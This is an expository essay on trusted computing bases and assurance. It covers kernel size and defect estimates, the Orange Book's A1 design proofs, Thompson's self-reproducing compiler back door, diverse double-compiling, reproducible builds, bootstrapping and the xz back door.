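In their retrospective, Karger and Schell compared Multics with Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), the National Security Agency's addition of mandatory access controls to Linux. Ring 0 of Multics occupied about 628,000 bytes in 1973, which people considered very large at the time. The SELinux module and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767,000 bytes, 2.8 times as much, not counting the Linux kernel itself. Karger and Schell warned that these numbers were inexact. The SELinux figure includes a long list of access rules as well as program code, but a mistake in the rules can be as harmful as one in the code.

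One argument for a small trusted computing base is that any code running in the processor's privileged mode can bypass every other protection, so all of it is part of the trusted computing base, whatever its job. The thesis student's leftover routine on Multics is an example. More code also takes more work to verify. Computer scientist Gernot Heiser's blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018) says the original proof of seL4, a kernel of about 9,000 lines, took 12 person-years and that the effort grows with the square of the size. Linux had about 26 million lines at the time, about 2,900 times as many as seL4. Nobody has tested whether the square law holds over such a range, but if it did, a proof of Linux would take about 100 million person-years.

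Even kernels built for security grew. MITRE's prototype for the PDP-11/45 had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Honeywell's SCOMP began as a secure communications processor for Multics and became the first system to earn an A1 rating. It had about 10,000 lines of Pascal in its kernel and 10,000 lines of trusted C outside it. Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX kernel, which the company later cancelled, had almost 50,000 statements.

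The table below illustrates how the expected number of defects grows with a system's size. It assumes half a defect per thousand lines in every system. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) gives this rate as the most optimistic published estimate. The last column also assumes that an attacker can exploit one defect in ten and that defects occur independently, so the chance that a system with *n* expected defects has no exploitable ones is e^(−*n*/10). The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured, and the sizes mix lines, statements and instructions.

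| System | Trusted code | Expected defects | Chance of no exploitable defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE prototype | 1,000 | 0.5 | 95% |
| SCOMP | 20,000 | 10 | 37% |
| VAX kernel | 50,000 | 25 | 8% |
| Multics, 1974 | 54,000 | 27 | 7% |
| Linux, around 2018 | 26 million | 13,000 | effectively zero |
| Windows 10 | 60–65 million | about 30,000 | effectively zero |

On these assumptions, halving ring 0 as Project Guardian proposed would have raised the chance that Multics had no holes from 7 to about 20 percent. Halving Linux would leave its chance at zero. Shrinking a large kernel is useful because it reduces the number of holes, but an attacker needs only one and will still find it. A kernel has to be very small before its owner can reasonably hope that it has no holes.

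The defect rate is probably an underestimate. Evaluators confirmed 70 flaws in Multics by attacking it, and functional testing in 1985 found about 72 more. Divided by the 54,000 lines of 1974, that is more than two and a half defects per thousand lines, counting only the flaws that were found. The figures for the two modern systems, however, overstate the amount of trusted code. The Linux total includes drivers for thousands of devices, but any one computer loads only a few of them. The Windows total comes from a Quora answer about the number of lines in Windows 10, which most likely covers the whole product and not just its kernel.

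### Why commercial kernels keep growing

Linux and Windows are monolithic, meaning that most of their services run inside the kernel. In a microkernel, only the basic mechanisms for sharing the hardware run in privileged mode. The file system, the network software and each device driver run as separate programs with limited permissions. According to Biggs and colleagues, the L4 family of microkernels grew from 6,000 to 9,000 lines of code in twenty years, while Linux grew by millions.

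Hardware accounts for much of the difference, because every new graphics card, network adapter or touchscreen needs a driver, and a monolithic kernel includes its drivers. Manufacturers can rarely shrink the kernel by removing services, because customers expect old programs to run on new versions. Shapiro saw existing insecure software as a main obstacle to more secure systems.

Designers have also moved code into kernels to make systems faster, as Microsoft did in 1996 with much of the graphics software of Windows NT. When a program asks a monolithic kernel for a service, the processor switches into privileged mode and back. With a microkernel, the request goes through the kernel to another program and the answer returns the same way, which takes four mode switches and two changes from one program's memory to another's. Early microkernels did this slowly, and IBM lost about $2 billion on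 an operating system built around one.

This objection has weakened since L4 appeared in 1993. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates the overhead for a busy Linux workload that makes 61,000 requests per second. He assumes that each request needs two round trips between programs, at 1,000 processor cycles per round trip, for a total of 122 million cycles per second. That is about 4 percent of one core running at 3 billion cycles per second, or 1 percent of a four-core processor. If Linux was already using a quarter of the processor, the work takes about 4 percent longer. Heiser leads the research behind seL4, and his figure is a calculation on a slide, not a measurement of a complete system. Still, the estimate would have to be several times too low before speed alone justified keeping everything in the kernel.

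### What a small kernel would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the security benefit. They took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical in a public database as of late 2017 and asked how each would have affected a hypothetical operating system that offered the same functions as Linux on top of seL4. They judged the harm to a hypothetical application that needed network access, file storage and a display. Two authors classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information to classify.

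| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the flaw's effect on the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Leaves only the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Still exposes or corrupts some data | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

A driver for wireless USB devices falls in the first group. It mishandled a negative number, so an attacker could overwrite kernel memory by sending a packet over Wi-Fi, and might take over the machine. In the microkernel design, the driver would be a separate program, and the attacker would control little more than the driver. The second group includes a memory-management bug on some Nexus phones. Even a microkernel has to manage memory itself, so only a proof would have excluded the bug. A flaw in a touchscreen driver belongs to the last group. The driver needed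 access to an internal connection through which an attacker could replace the phone's startup software and gain control before any kernel had started.

The paper's main claim is that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes 43 flaws that would still expose or corrupt data, on the grounds that the attacker would not control the whole machine. This distinction may matter little to a user whose files leak. It is more informative that 40 percent of the flaws would be removed, and that 57 percent would be either removed or reduced to the loss of one service. Dividing the system into separate programs would be enough to remove most of that 40 percent, without the proof.

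These numbers come from judgements by researchers who develop seL4 about a system that nobody had built. They assumed that the application had no bugs and that its programmers had designed it to distrust the operating system, for example by encrypting its files. They acknowledged that most existing applications meet neither condition, and put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The sample is also skewed towards two years, since 74 of the 115 flaws carry identifiers from 2016 or 2017. One assumption counts against the researchers' own case, because they treated any takeover of the screen as harmful even where an attacker could do little with it.

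In practice, a small kernel helps but is not enough. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that a typical monolithic kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel, but notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels: QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

### What lies outside the kernel

A kernel determines which programs can reach which data, but not what a program does with the data it is allowed to reach. Suppose someone opens a malicious attachment on a home computer. The program inside runs with her permissions, so it can copy her letters, encrypt her photographs and take her saved browser passwords even if the kernel works perfectly. The Air Force's mandatory controls limited this kind of damage by keeping classification levels apart, but on a home computer everything of value belongs to one person at one level.

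This objection is correct about most personal computers, and it changes which software has to be trusted, because the size of the trusted computing base depends on the security policy. A kernel of 10,000 lines may be enough to stop one user's program from reading another's files. Preventing anyone from emptying a customer's bank account also requires trusting the browser and the bank's own software, which together are far larger than any microkernel. Evaluators faced the same problem with Multics. They left its network software out of the evaluation, so the B2 rating did not cover an attack over a network.

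A small kernel can still help by giving each application access only to the files and devices it needs. Malware in an attachment would then reach very little. But someone has to decide what each application needs, and programmers have to rewrite applications designed to run with all of their user's permissions.

Recent changes in commercial systems have been narrower. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, part of which ran in the Windows kernel, crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2025 Microsoft began to give security companies previews of a way to run their products outside the kernel. This should prevent a repeat of that accident, but it does not move most of Windows' own privileged code. Heiser's group is going much further with LionsOS, a new operating system on seL4 that divides its services into small separate parts. The group designed it for embedded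 devices and machines that control physical equipment, which have far fewer old programs to support than a desktop computer.

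## What the Orange Book's highest class required to be proved

Keeping the trusted code small makes it easier to check, but a buyer still needs to know how thoroughly it was checked. In 1981 the Pentagon set up a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency to evaluate commercial systems. The Center wrote the Orange Book to tell manufacturers what to build and to give buyers a grade to ask for. The top grade, A1, required a proof about the design, but no grade required a proof of the code.

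### Seven classes

Schaefer, who became the Center's chief scientist in 1982, recalls an early dispute about how to grade systems. A MITRE report proposed letting each developer pick from a menu the security features and kinds of assurance that suited the intended use. Schell, by then the Center's deputy director, replied that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but not how to compare rival technical designs, so they needed a short list in strict order. His view prevailed. Daniel Edwards labelled the classes like bond ratings, with numbers that rise within each letter, so that nobody could later add a class weaker than the lowest one in a division.

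The last column of the table gives examples that the authors had in mind in their draft of May 1982.

| Class | What it adds to the class below | Example in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: for products that fail every other class | none |
| C1 | Logins, discretionary access control, an operating system that protects itself | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability and a log of security events | RACF, an add-on for IBM mainframes |
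| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and files | GCOS with security added |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything visible outside the trusted computing base, a formal security model, attention to covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | Separation of security code from other code, evidence that the system meets the reference monitor requirements | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
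| A1 | A formal top-level specification shown to be consistent with the model, formal covert channel analysis, trusted distribution | SCOMP, KVM/370 |

A system had to meet every requirement of its class and of all the classes below. KVM/370, the kernel for IBM's System/370 computers, ran several complete operating systems side by side but could not detect which person inside one of them was using which file. By Schaefer's account, it satisfied the architecture and verification requirements of A1 but lacked the individual access controls of C1 and the accountability of C2, so it would have been rated D.

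A1 required more assurance than B3 but almost no new features, so a user who moved from a B3 system to an A1 system would have noticed little difference.

### An A1 proof, step by step

The final text, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), lists the documents that an A1 developer had to produce and the links between them.

The developer starts with a formal model of the security policy, usually Bell and LaPadula's. One of its rules is that a program can have a file open for reading only if the program's level dominates the file's.

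Next comes the formal top-level specification. This describes the trusted computing base as other programs see it, in a mathematical language. For each call that a program can make, it gives the effects, the exceptions and the error messages, and leaves out how the code produces them. Here is a simplified entry for a call by which program *s* opens file *f*:

```
open_read(s, f):
    exception "no such file":   f does not exist
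    exception "access denied":  level(s) does not dominate level(f)
    effect:  add (s, f, read) to the table of open files
```

The proof has to show that no call can break the rule. Suppose that the rule holds before the call. If either exception applies, the table does not change. If neither applies, the call adds one entry, and the level of *s* must dominate the level of *f*, because otherwise the second exception would have applied. Either way, the rule still holds after the call. The developer repeats this argument for every call, and induction covers every sequence of calls. A real kernel has many calls that change several tables at once, so developers used software to manage the proofs. Even then, the Department of Defense accepted "a combination of formal and informal techniques" at this step, rather than a fully formal proof. The work had to meet the standard that the developer's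 chosen tool could reach.

The example obeys the rule but still leaks information. A Trojan horse running at Secret can create or delete a Secret file called *x*. An unclassified accomplice then tries to open *x* and learns one bit from the error message. Developers had to search for covert channels at both B3 and A1, but at A1 they had to use formal methods. A tool by Richard Feiertag of SRI traced the flow of information between the variables in a specification. This kind of analysis would show that the existence of a Secret file affects a message that an unclassified program can see. The designer can close the channel by having the system return "not available" whether or not the file exists.

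The last step links the specification to the source code, and here the standard asked only for a "manual or other mapping". Somebody goes through the specification, finds the code that carries out each element, and argues informally that the two correspond. Suppose that the code is:

```
open_read(request):
    if request.name does not exist, or
       level(caller) does not dominate level(request.name):
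           return "not available"
    add (caller, request.name, read) to the table of open files
```

Even if a reviewer can match every line of the code to the corrected specification, the code may still contain the mistake that MIT's researchers had found in Multics. If the request is in the caller's memory, the caller can replace the file name after the check but before the last line runs, and so open a Secret file. The specification treats the call as one indivisible step, so no proof about the specification can reveal this mistake.

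Testing was supposed to catch flaws that the mapping missed. A team that thoroughly understood the implementation had to study the source code and the object code (the machine instructions that the processor runs) and try to break in. A system passed if the team found no design flaws and only a few correctable programming flaws, and if there was "reasonable confidence that few remain". Allowing a few flaws to remain was a large concession for the highest class, because an attacker needs only one.

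A1 also required trusted distribution, procedures to confirm that the software and hardware a customer receives exactly match the manufacturer's master copies. This protects against tampering in transit, but it would not have stopped the trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Honeywell's own copy of Multics. To counter that threat, the developer had to guard the master copies and compare each new version with the last to confirm that it contained only the intended changes.

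### The attempts to prove code

Earlier proposals for the criteria called for more proof than the Orange Book did. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a scale in which level 4 required proof that the design satisfied the model, level 5 extended the proof to the source code, and level 6 called for analysis of the object code and verification of the hardware. Nibaldi acknowledged that the hardware work was out of reach for the 1980s. The draft of May 1982 assigned code proof to class A2, "Verified Implementation", but named no candidate for it.

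By then several projects had tried to prove code and had not finished. SRI began its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The SRI group designed a whole operating system rather than just a kernel because it thought a kernel tied the design too closely to one security model. The formal specification filled 400 pages. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the group worked hard to show that the specification satisfied the model, and did some work on proving the implementation. After seven years, the group suggested in its own report that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

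In the late 1970s, a group at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to run Unix securely on a PDP-11. It spent less time on specifications and more on verifying the kernel's low-level code. The group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and claimed it could finish with enough resources, but it never did. The verified part was evidence that the method could work, but it gave users little protection while the rest of the kernel remained unproved.

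Autodin II was a practical project, a Pentagon network meant to carry traffic at several classification levels. In late 1976 the Pentagon chose a team led by Western Union that proposed a security kernel and formal verification. The request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or said what the formal work should consist of, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network passed its security certification two and a half years late. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled it and revived the rival plan, which relied on encryption. Verification was not the only issue, since cost and doubts about whether the network could survive an attack also counted against it.

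The authors dropped A2 in January 1983. Schaefer explains that defining a class beyond the state of the art made no sense, since they would have to redefine it if code proof ever became practical. They replaced it with a page headed "Beyond Class (A1)", where they predicted that future systems would have proofs down to the source code "where feasible" and warned that code proofs had succeeded only when the lowest-level specification closely resembled the code. At least one government contract nevertheless required an A2 product, so that the purchase would not become obsolete.

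### How much labour a code proof needed

One early code proof did succeed, for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines verified with a tool called Gypsy. Using that project as a benchmark, the verification researchers Young and McHugh estimated in 1987 that a highly trained specialist could produce perhaps two to six verified lines per working day, and that there were fewer than 200 such specialists. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote both figures.

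In a year of 220 working days, one specialist would verify 440 to 1,320 lines. SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of trusted code, so a proof would have taken 15 to 45 person-years. The VAX kernel's 50,000 statements would have taken 38 to 114 person-years. A tenth of all existing specialists, working on nothing else, would have needed roughly two to six years to complete the VAX proof.

These estimates assume that a large program takes no longer per line than a small one, which is optimistic. If effort grows with the square of the size, as Heiser maintains, SCOMP would have needed about 75 to 230 person-years, or 25 times the labour of the Encrypted Packet Interface instead of five times. The rate looks realistic for a kernel, though. Heiser's figures for the seL4 proof work out at 3.4 lines a day, in the middle of the range that Young and McHugh gave decades earlier.

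A government determined to have one kernel's code proved in 1983 could probably have paid for it. But the Orange Book was for commercial products, and a manufacturer would have had to repeat part of the work whenever it changed the code.

### The tools and the people who used them

The Center endorsed three sets of tools for A1 proofs: Gypsy, from Donald Good's group at the University of Texas; the Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM), which SRI developed and used for PSOS; and the Formal Development Methodology (FDM), from the System Development Corporation. Each needed a skilled operator. Stephen Walker, who directed the Pentagon's computer security initiative, had written in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on anything else. He had made verification his main technical priority.

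Walker later complained that endorsement had held the tools back. Their makers had to put great effort into converting them to run on the Center's Multics computer, just as everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could see or use them. His complaint was partly about a turf war with the agency that ran the Center, but converting the tools did take effort that could have gone into better provers.

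Verifying Honeywell's SCOMP took a very large effort, according to a 1985 account by Benzel that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. The tools were often slow and hard to use, and they could not fully process a complex specification, so many parts needed tedious analysis by hand. Schaefer reports that nobody could verify the trusted programs outside the kernel directly against the rules on information flow, in SCOMP or in other kernel-based systems, because a program that shares out resources among all levels can always serve as a covert channel, even if it works exactly as specified.

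The System Development Corporation had trouble with people as well as tools. Clark Weissman, who worked on its secure systems, described several failures on early projects such as Autodin II. The company first gave formal specifications to its programmers, who treated them like code and could neither understand them nor prove anything about them. It then gave the job to mathematicians, who worked apart from the programmers. The specification and the code "were in a race to finish, and code won". The programmers changed the design without updating the written version, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their specification from the code, too late for a proof to stop anyone from building a flawed design.

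The company did better with Blacker, a project it began in 1984 to build a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network. It taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the mathematicians in the programming tools. The mathematicians also had to check the quality of all the design documents and later the code. They spent many hours reading both and found problems early. They still wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before they got the level of detail right. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991.

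The Blacker proof had a large gap because it left out encryption, which the devices partly relied on to protect a network. The team applied its design proof only to the access rules because it had no worked example of a formal specification for encryption and judged combining the two to be beyond the state of the art. Even the access rules took some interpretation, since it is not always obvious what counts as a subject or an object in a network.

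### Was a proof of the design worth having?

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who wrote the theorem prover SRI used in its early work, thought the government was fooling itself. In 1985 they wrote that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until somebody shows that the running program implements the design. They especially scorned projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specifications. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Defense Department had published standards authorising it.

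Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics before joining the PSOS project, defended the practice. He thought it unrealistic to prove a system from top to bottom, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation ended. He also argued that code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought looking for flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit, and he saw the proof mainly as a way to find them.

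The evaluation of Multics supports Boyer and Moore. None of the flaws it confirmed was a design error, so even a perfect design proof would not have prevented them. But Multics had already been through years of scrutiny, and a new design would probably have had more mistakes for a proof to find. Weissman's account of Autodin II also matches Boyer and Moore's description of separate teams, although Blacker suggests that better management could fix that problem without a code proof.

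Designs also change, which weakens Neumann's point about changing versions. The A1 developer had to keep the specification and its mapping to the code up to date for the life of the product. Digital's VAX team never completed its formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and one of its managers admitted that the proof work and the programming were never ideally coupled. Neumann was right about priorities, though. System Z had shown that a design can satisfy a formal definition and still protect nothing, and proving the code of such a system would only have confirmed that it matched an insecure design.

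Because proving code was so expensive, a manufacturer in 1985 could realistically choose only between a design proof and no proof. A design proof was the better choice if it led people to find flaws, as Neumann wanted. It justified trust in the finished product only to the extent that the informal mapping and the tests were sound. The name of the class, "Verified Design", correctly described what was proved, but a buyer could easily miss the difference between a verified design and a verified product. Schaefer recalls customers who insisted on A1 where B1 would have been enough, because they wanted the best that money could buy.

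Boyer and Moore's standard was also stricter than a proof of the source code, because they asked for evidence about the running program. The A1 mapping stopped at the source code, which still had to be compiled before it could run.

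## The compiler attack that source code inspection cannot find

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Anyone who reads source code, or proves something about it, relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. The Air Force's 1974 evaluation of Multics had already explained how an attacker could exploit that reliance.

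Karger and Schell planted their trap doors by altering Multics binaries directly. In their 1974 report, they suggested that customers could defend themselves by recompiling the system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source for this purpose. But they also wrote that a trap door in the PL/I compiler's binary could add trap doors to the operating system whenever someone compiled it. Because the compiler was itself written in PL/I, the trap door could also recognise when it was compiling the compiler and copy itself into the new binary. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on detecting such trap doors, quotes the report's description of them as "quite practical to implement".

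Because of this threat, the Orange Book required A1 developers to build new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. That rule makes it harder to replace the compiler with a corrupt one, but does not help if the compiler was corrupt from the start.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, carried out the attack at Bell Labs and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

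### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with an old student exercise: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This looks impossible, because a program that contained its own text would also have to contain the text of that text, and so on. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data. In English it looks like this:

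> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the whole line again. Thompson's version, a C program, can also carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces with the rest.

The second stage concerns compilers written in their own language, where programmers use each version to compile the next. C programmers write special characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose they want to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The compiler's source cannot yet define `\v` as `\v`, because the existing binary does not recognise the symbol. So they write the character's code number, 11, then compile the source and install the new binary. After that they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but each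 new binary gets it from the binary used to compile the source.

Thompson then combined the two ideas. He added code to the C compiler that recognized the source of the login program and miscompiled it, so that the resulting program accepted a password of his choice as well as the user's own. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognized the source of the compiler itself and used the self-reproducing trick to insert both additions. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted the additions from the source. From then on, the corrupt binary turned the clean compiler source into another corrupt compiler, and the clean login source into a login program with a back door.

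Thompson used the compiler against another group at Bell Labs. He had also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays the instructions in a binary, to hide the extra code. On his website, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler corrects his dissertation's statement that nobody ever detected the attack. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed and experimented until the self-reproduction stopped working, though Thompson doubts that they understood what they had found.

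Confirmed attacks of this type are very rare. Wheeler repeats one programmer's story of a former graduate student who corrupted a compiler and a login program in the same way, but the story rests on that programmer's own account. Attackers usually have easier options. In 2015 somebody persuaded iPhone app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit did not have to reproduce itself, and the security company FireEye estimated that it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

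### What follows for a proof about source code

Thompson concluded that no amount of examining or verifying source code can protect people who run untrusted code. Suppose a team proves that a kernel's routine for opening files never opens one above the caller's security level. A corrupt compiler could recognise the routine and add an exception for one account. The proof would still be correct for the source code, but not for the binary that the computer runs. The team would also need the evidence that Boyer and Moore demanded, which is that the binary does what the source specifies.

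Proving the compiler correct doesn't automatically close this gap, because a proof about its source doesn't rule out a back door in the binary that compiled that source. Thompson added that he could have attacked an assembler, a loader (which puts programs into memory) or the processor's microcode instead, and that back doors become harder to find at lower levels.

Proofs about source code are still useful. They would exclude many mistakes of the kind that evaluators found in Multics, which even an uncorrupted compiler would carry into the compiled program. Thompson's attack also has a practical weakness, because the corrupt compiler has to recognise its targets. If programmers rewrite the login program or the compiler thoroughly enough, the hidden code may no longer recognise them, so an attacker who wants a back door to last for decades has to predict how other people will change their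 software.

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. His demonstration supports a weaker conclusion, that they need a way to check the binary without relying on the suspect compiler. Researchers later provided such a check for the seL4 kernel by proving that its binary matched its source.

### Checking one compiler with another

Some obvious checks fail to detect the attack. Recompiling the compiler does not help if the only compiler available is the corrupt one. Many compilers have a self-test that compiles their own source repeatedly and checks that the last two results match. Thompson's compiler would pass this test because it reproduces itself consistently. Comparing the binary with the source by hand is impractical for a program as large as a compiler.

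Henry Spencer suggested a better check in a very short posting in 1998. Wheeler developed it into a procedure that he calls diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the suspect binary and *S* its published source, and let *T* be a second compiler from somewhere else that can compile *S*. Write *c*(*S*, *X*) for the binary that results from compiling *S* with compiler *X*. In the simplest case, the supplier claims to have made *A* by compiling *S* with an earlier binary of the same source. The check has three steps:

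1. Compile *S* with the second compiler, to get *B*₁ = *c*(*S*, *T*).
2. Compile *S* again with the result, to get *B*₂ = *c*(*S*, *B*₁).
3. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ will almost certainly differ from *A*, because two compilers rarely translate a large program into the same instructions. *T* may even produce code for a different type of processor. But different translations of a program can still produce the same output. Wheeler's example is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, and both binaries will print 4. In the second step, the program is a compiler and its output is a binary. If *A* came from *S*, then *B*₁ and the binary that the supplier used are two translations of the same compiler, so when they compile *S*, their outputs (*B*₂ and *A*, respectively) should be identical.

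Now suppose that *A* is Thompson's compiler. *T* does not contain his additions, so it translates the clean source into a clean *B*₁, which produces a clean *B*₂. *A* contains the additions and *B*₂ does not, so the two do not match.

If the supplier used an older version of the compiler to build *A*, the first step has to start from the source of that older version. Wheeler's dissertation covers this general case with a formal proof, which he produced with an automatic theorem prover and verified with a separate proof checker. It establishes that if *B*₂ and *A* are identical and the assumptions hold, then *A* corresponds exactly to *S*. Three of the assumptions matter most in practice:

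- The second compiler, and the computer and tools used for the check, contain no hidden code that affects this particular job. *T* could be malicious in other ways without spoiling the result.
- The second compiler interprets the source as its authors intended, including any non-standard features of the language that they used.
- The compiler that the source describes is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.

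A match does not prove that the source is harmless or correct, because a back door written openly in *S* will appear in both binaries and pass the check. People still have to read the source, but they no longer have to read the binary. A mismatch is less informative because it shows that one of the assumptions failed but not which one.

One objection comes from experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programmers working separately from the same specification tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs. If independent programs share faults, two compilers might too. Wheeler replies that his check requires only that the compilers not share a back door, and that nobody writes an elaborate self-reproducing attack by accident. This is convincing for accidents, but it doesn't exclude an intelligence service that has corrupted several popular compilers. However, the defender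 can choose *T* after the attack has taken place, keep his choice secret or write a compiler himself. His own compiler can be very slow and needs to compile only one program. A compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert, could also serve as *T*.

Wheeler tried the procedure on several compilers. The Tiny C Compiler failed at first, though he had no reason to suspect it. He traced the failure to two ordinary bugs. One made the compiler mishandle some small negative numbers, and the other left two unused bytes with arbitrary contents. After he worked around both, the binaries matched. He also tested two small Lisp compilers, one of which a researcher had deliberately corrupted. Only the corrupted one failed, and the differing bytes immediately pointed to code about a login program.

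His largest test used GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, with Intel's commercial compiler as *T*. He got identical results, but only for a binary he had built for the experiment. He and a colleague had failed to regenerate the GCC binary that came with Fedora Linux, because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into it. Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC, so he used an old one. He also left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the test. The test showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not show that a compiler people were using was free of the attack.

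A successful check of one compiler release also does not cover later releases. An attacker could put malicious code into version 2 of a compiler's source and remove it from version 3. If the supplier compiles version 3 with the corrupt binary of version 2, the back door survives, although the sources of versions 1 and 3 are clean. Wheeler recommends repeating the check for every release.

### Reproducible builds

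Fedora's missing records are part of a common problem. If two people compile the same source with the same tools, they often get different binaries for harmless reasons. The tools may insert the date and time, for example, and Wheeler's copy of GCC contained the name of the directory where he had built it. Nobody can then tell by comparing the binaries whether somebody tampered with one of them.

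A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always give the same binary. Chris Lamb, a programmer who works on the Reproducible Builds project, says its motivation is to let several third parties build a program independently and agree on whether anyone compromised it (Lamb 2025, *free software activities in october 2025*). The technique works well against an attack on one supplier's build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, malware on the company's build system swapped a source file during compilation, and customers received a network management program with a back door. Anyone who rebuilt the program elsewhere from the genuine source would have got a different binary.

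Volunteers have been moving from making builds reproducible to checking what distributors ship. In February 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) described reproduce.debian.net, a service introduced over the previous year that tries to rebuild packages from official Linux repositories. Its April report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) lists similar work elsewhere, including verification support in openSUSE's build service and a monitoring system for NixOS, another Linux distribution. The work is still unfinished, and Lamb (2026) submitted more than eleven patches for individual packages in July 2026 alone.

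App stores cause a different problem because they can change the developer's binary before it reaches the user's phone. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Apple encrypts even free apps, so obtaining the program for comparison requires a jailbroken phone.

Reproducible builds cannot expose Thompson's attack if everyone starts with the same corrupt compiler, because every build will contain the same back door. But diverse double-compiling depends on reproducible builds, because it checks whether two compiled binaries match exactly.

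### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrapping avoids the corrupt compiler by building a new one, starting from a binary so small that a person can check every byte. This seed does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The builder uses it to make a slightly better tool, then a simple assembler, a basic C compiler, an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one. People can read the source for every step after the seed.

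In April 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a version of Linux, announced that they could build its more than 22,000 packages from a seed of 357 bytes. They still used an existing Linux kernel and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to run the build. Neither supplied the compiler's code, but either could have interfered with it if malicious.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler in the Guix chain, checked it with diverse double-compiling. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of his method on a real binary outside his own work. He adds that the result raises confidence only somewhat, because all three checks relied on GCC and shared other components.

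Work on bootstrapping continues. The August 2025 report from Reproducible Builds (2025) covers a presentation of live-bootstrap, a project that also builds a full set of tools from a tiny seed. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau presented a C toolchain that starts from the Unix shell instead of a special binary. Users can build such a toolchain on many existing computers, but they have to trust the shell.

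None of these methods checks the processor either. Diverse double-compiling could work for hardware in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor back door that a single employee at a chip factory could add with as little as one extra gate.

### The xz back door

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test computer were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a back door that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Freund found it before it reached the stable releases of the major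 Linux distributions.

Jia Tan did not modify the compiler, but hid the malicious code in binary files that looked like samples for testing the compression software. An altered build script extracted the code and linked it into the xz library only when someone built a package for certain Linux systems. The test files were in the project's public repository, where other programmers could see them, but the altered script was only in the release archives, the bundles of source that Linux distributors download.

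| Defence | Thompson's compiler | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or proving the program's source | No | No | No, unless it covers the build script and test files |
| Reproducible builds | No, if everyone uses the corrupt compiler | Yes | No, if everyone uses the same release archive |
| Diverse double-compiling | Yes | No | No |
| Bootstrapping from a small seed | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing the release archive with the repository | No | No | Yes, if someone investigates the differences |

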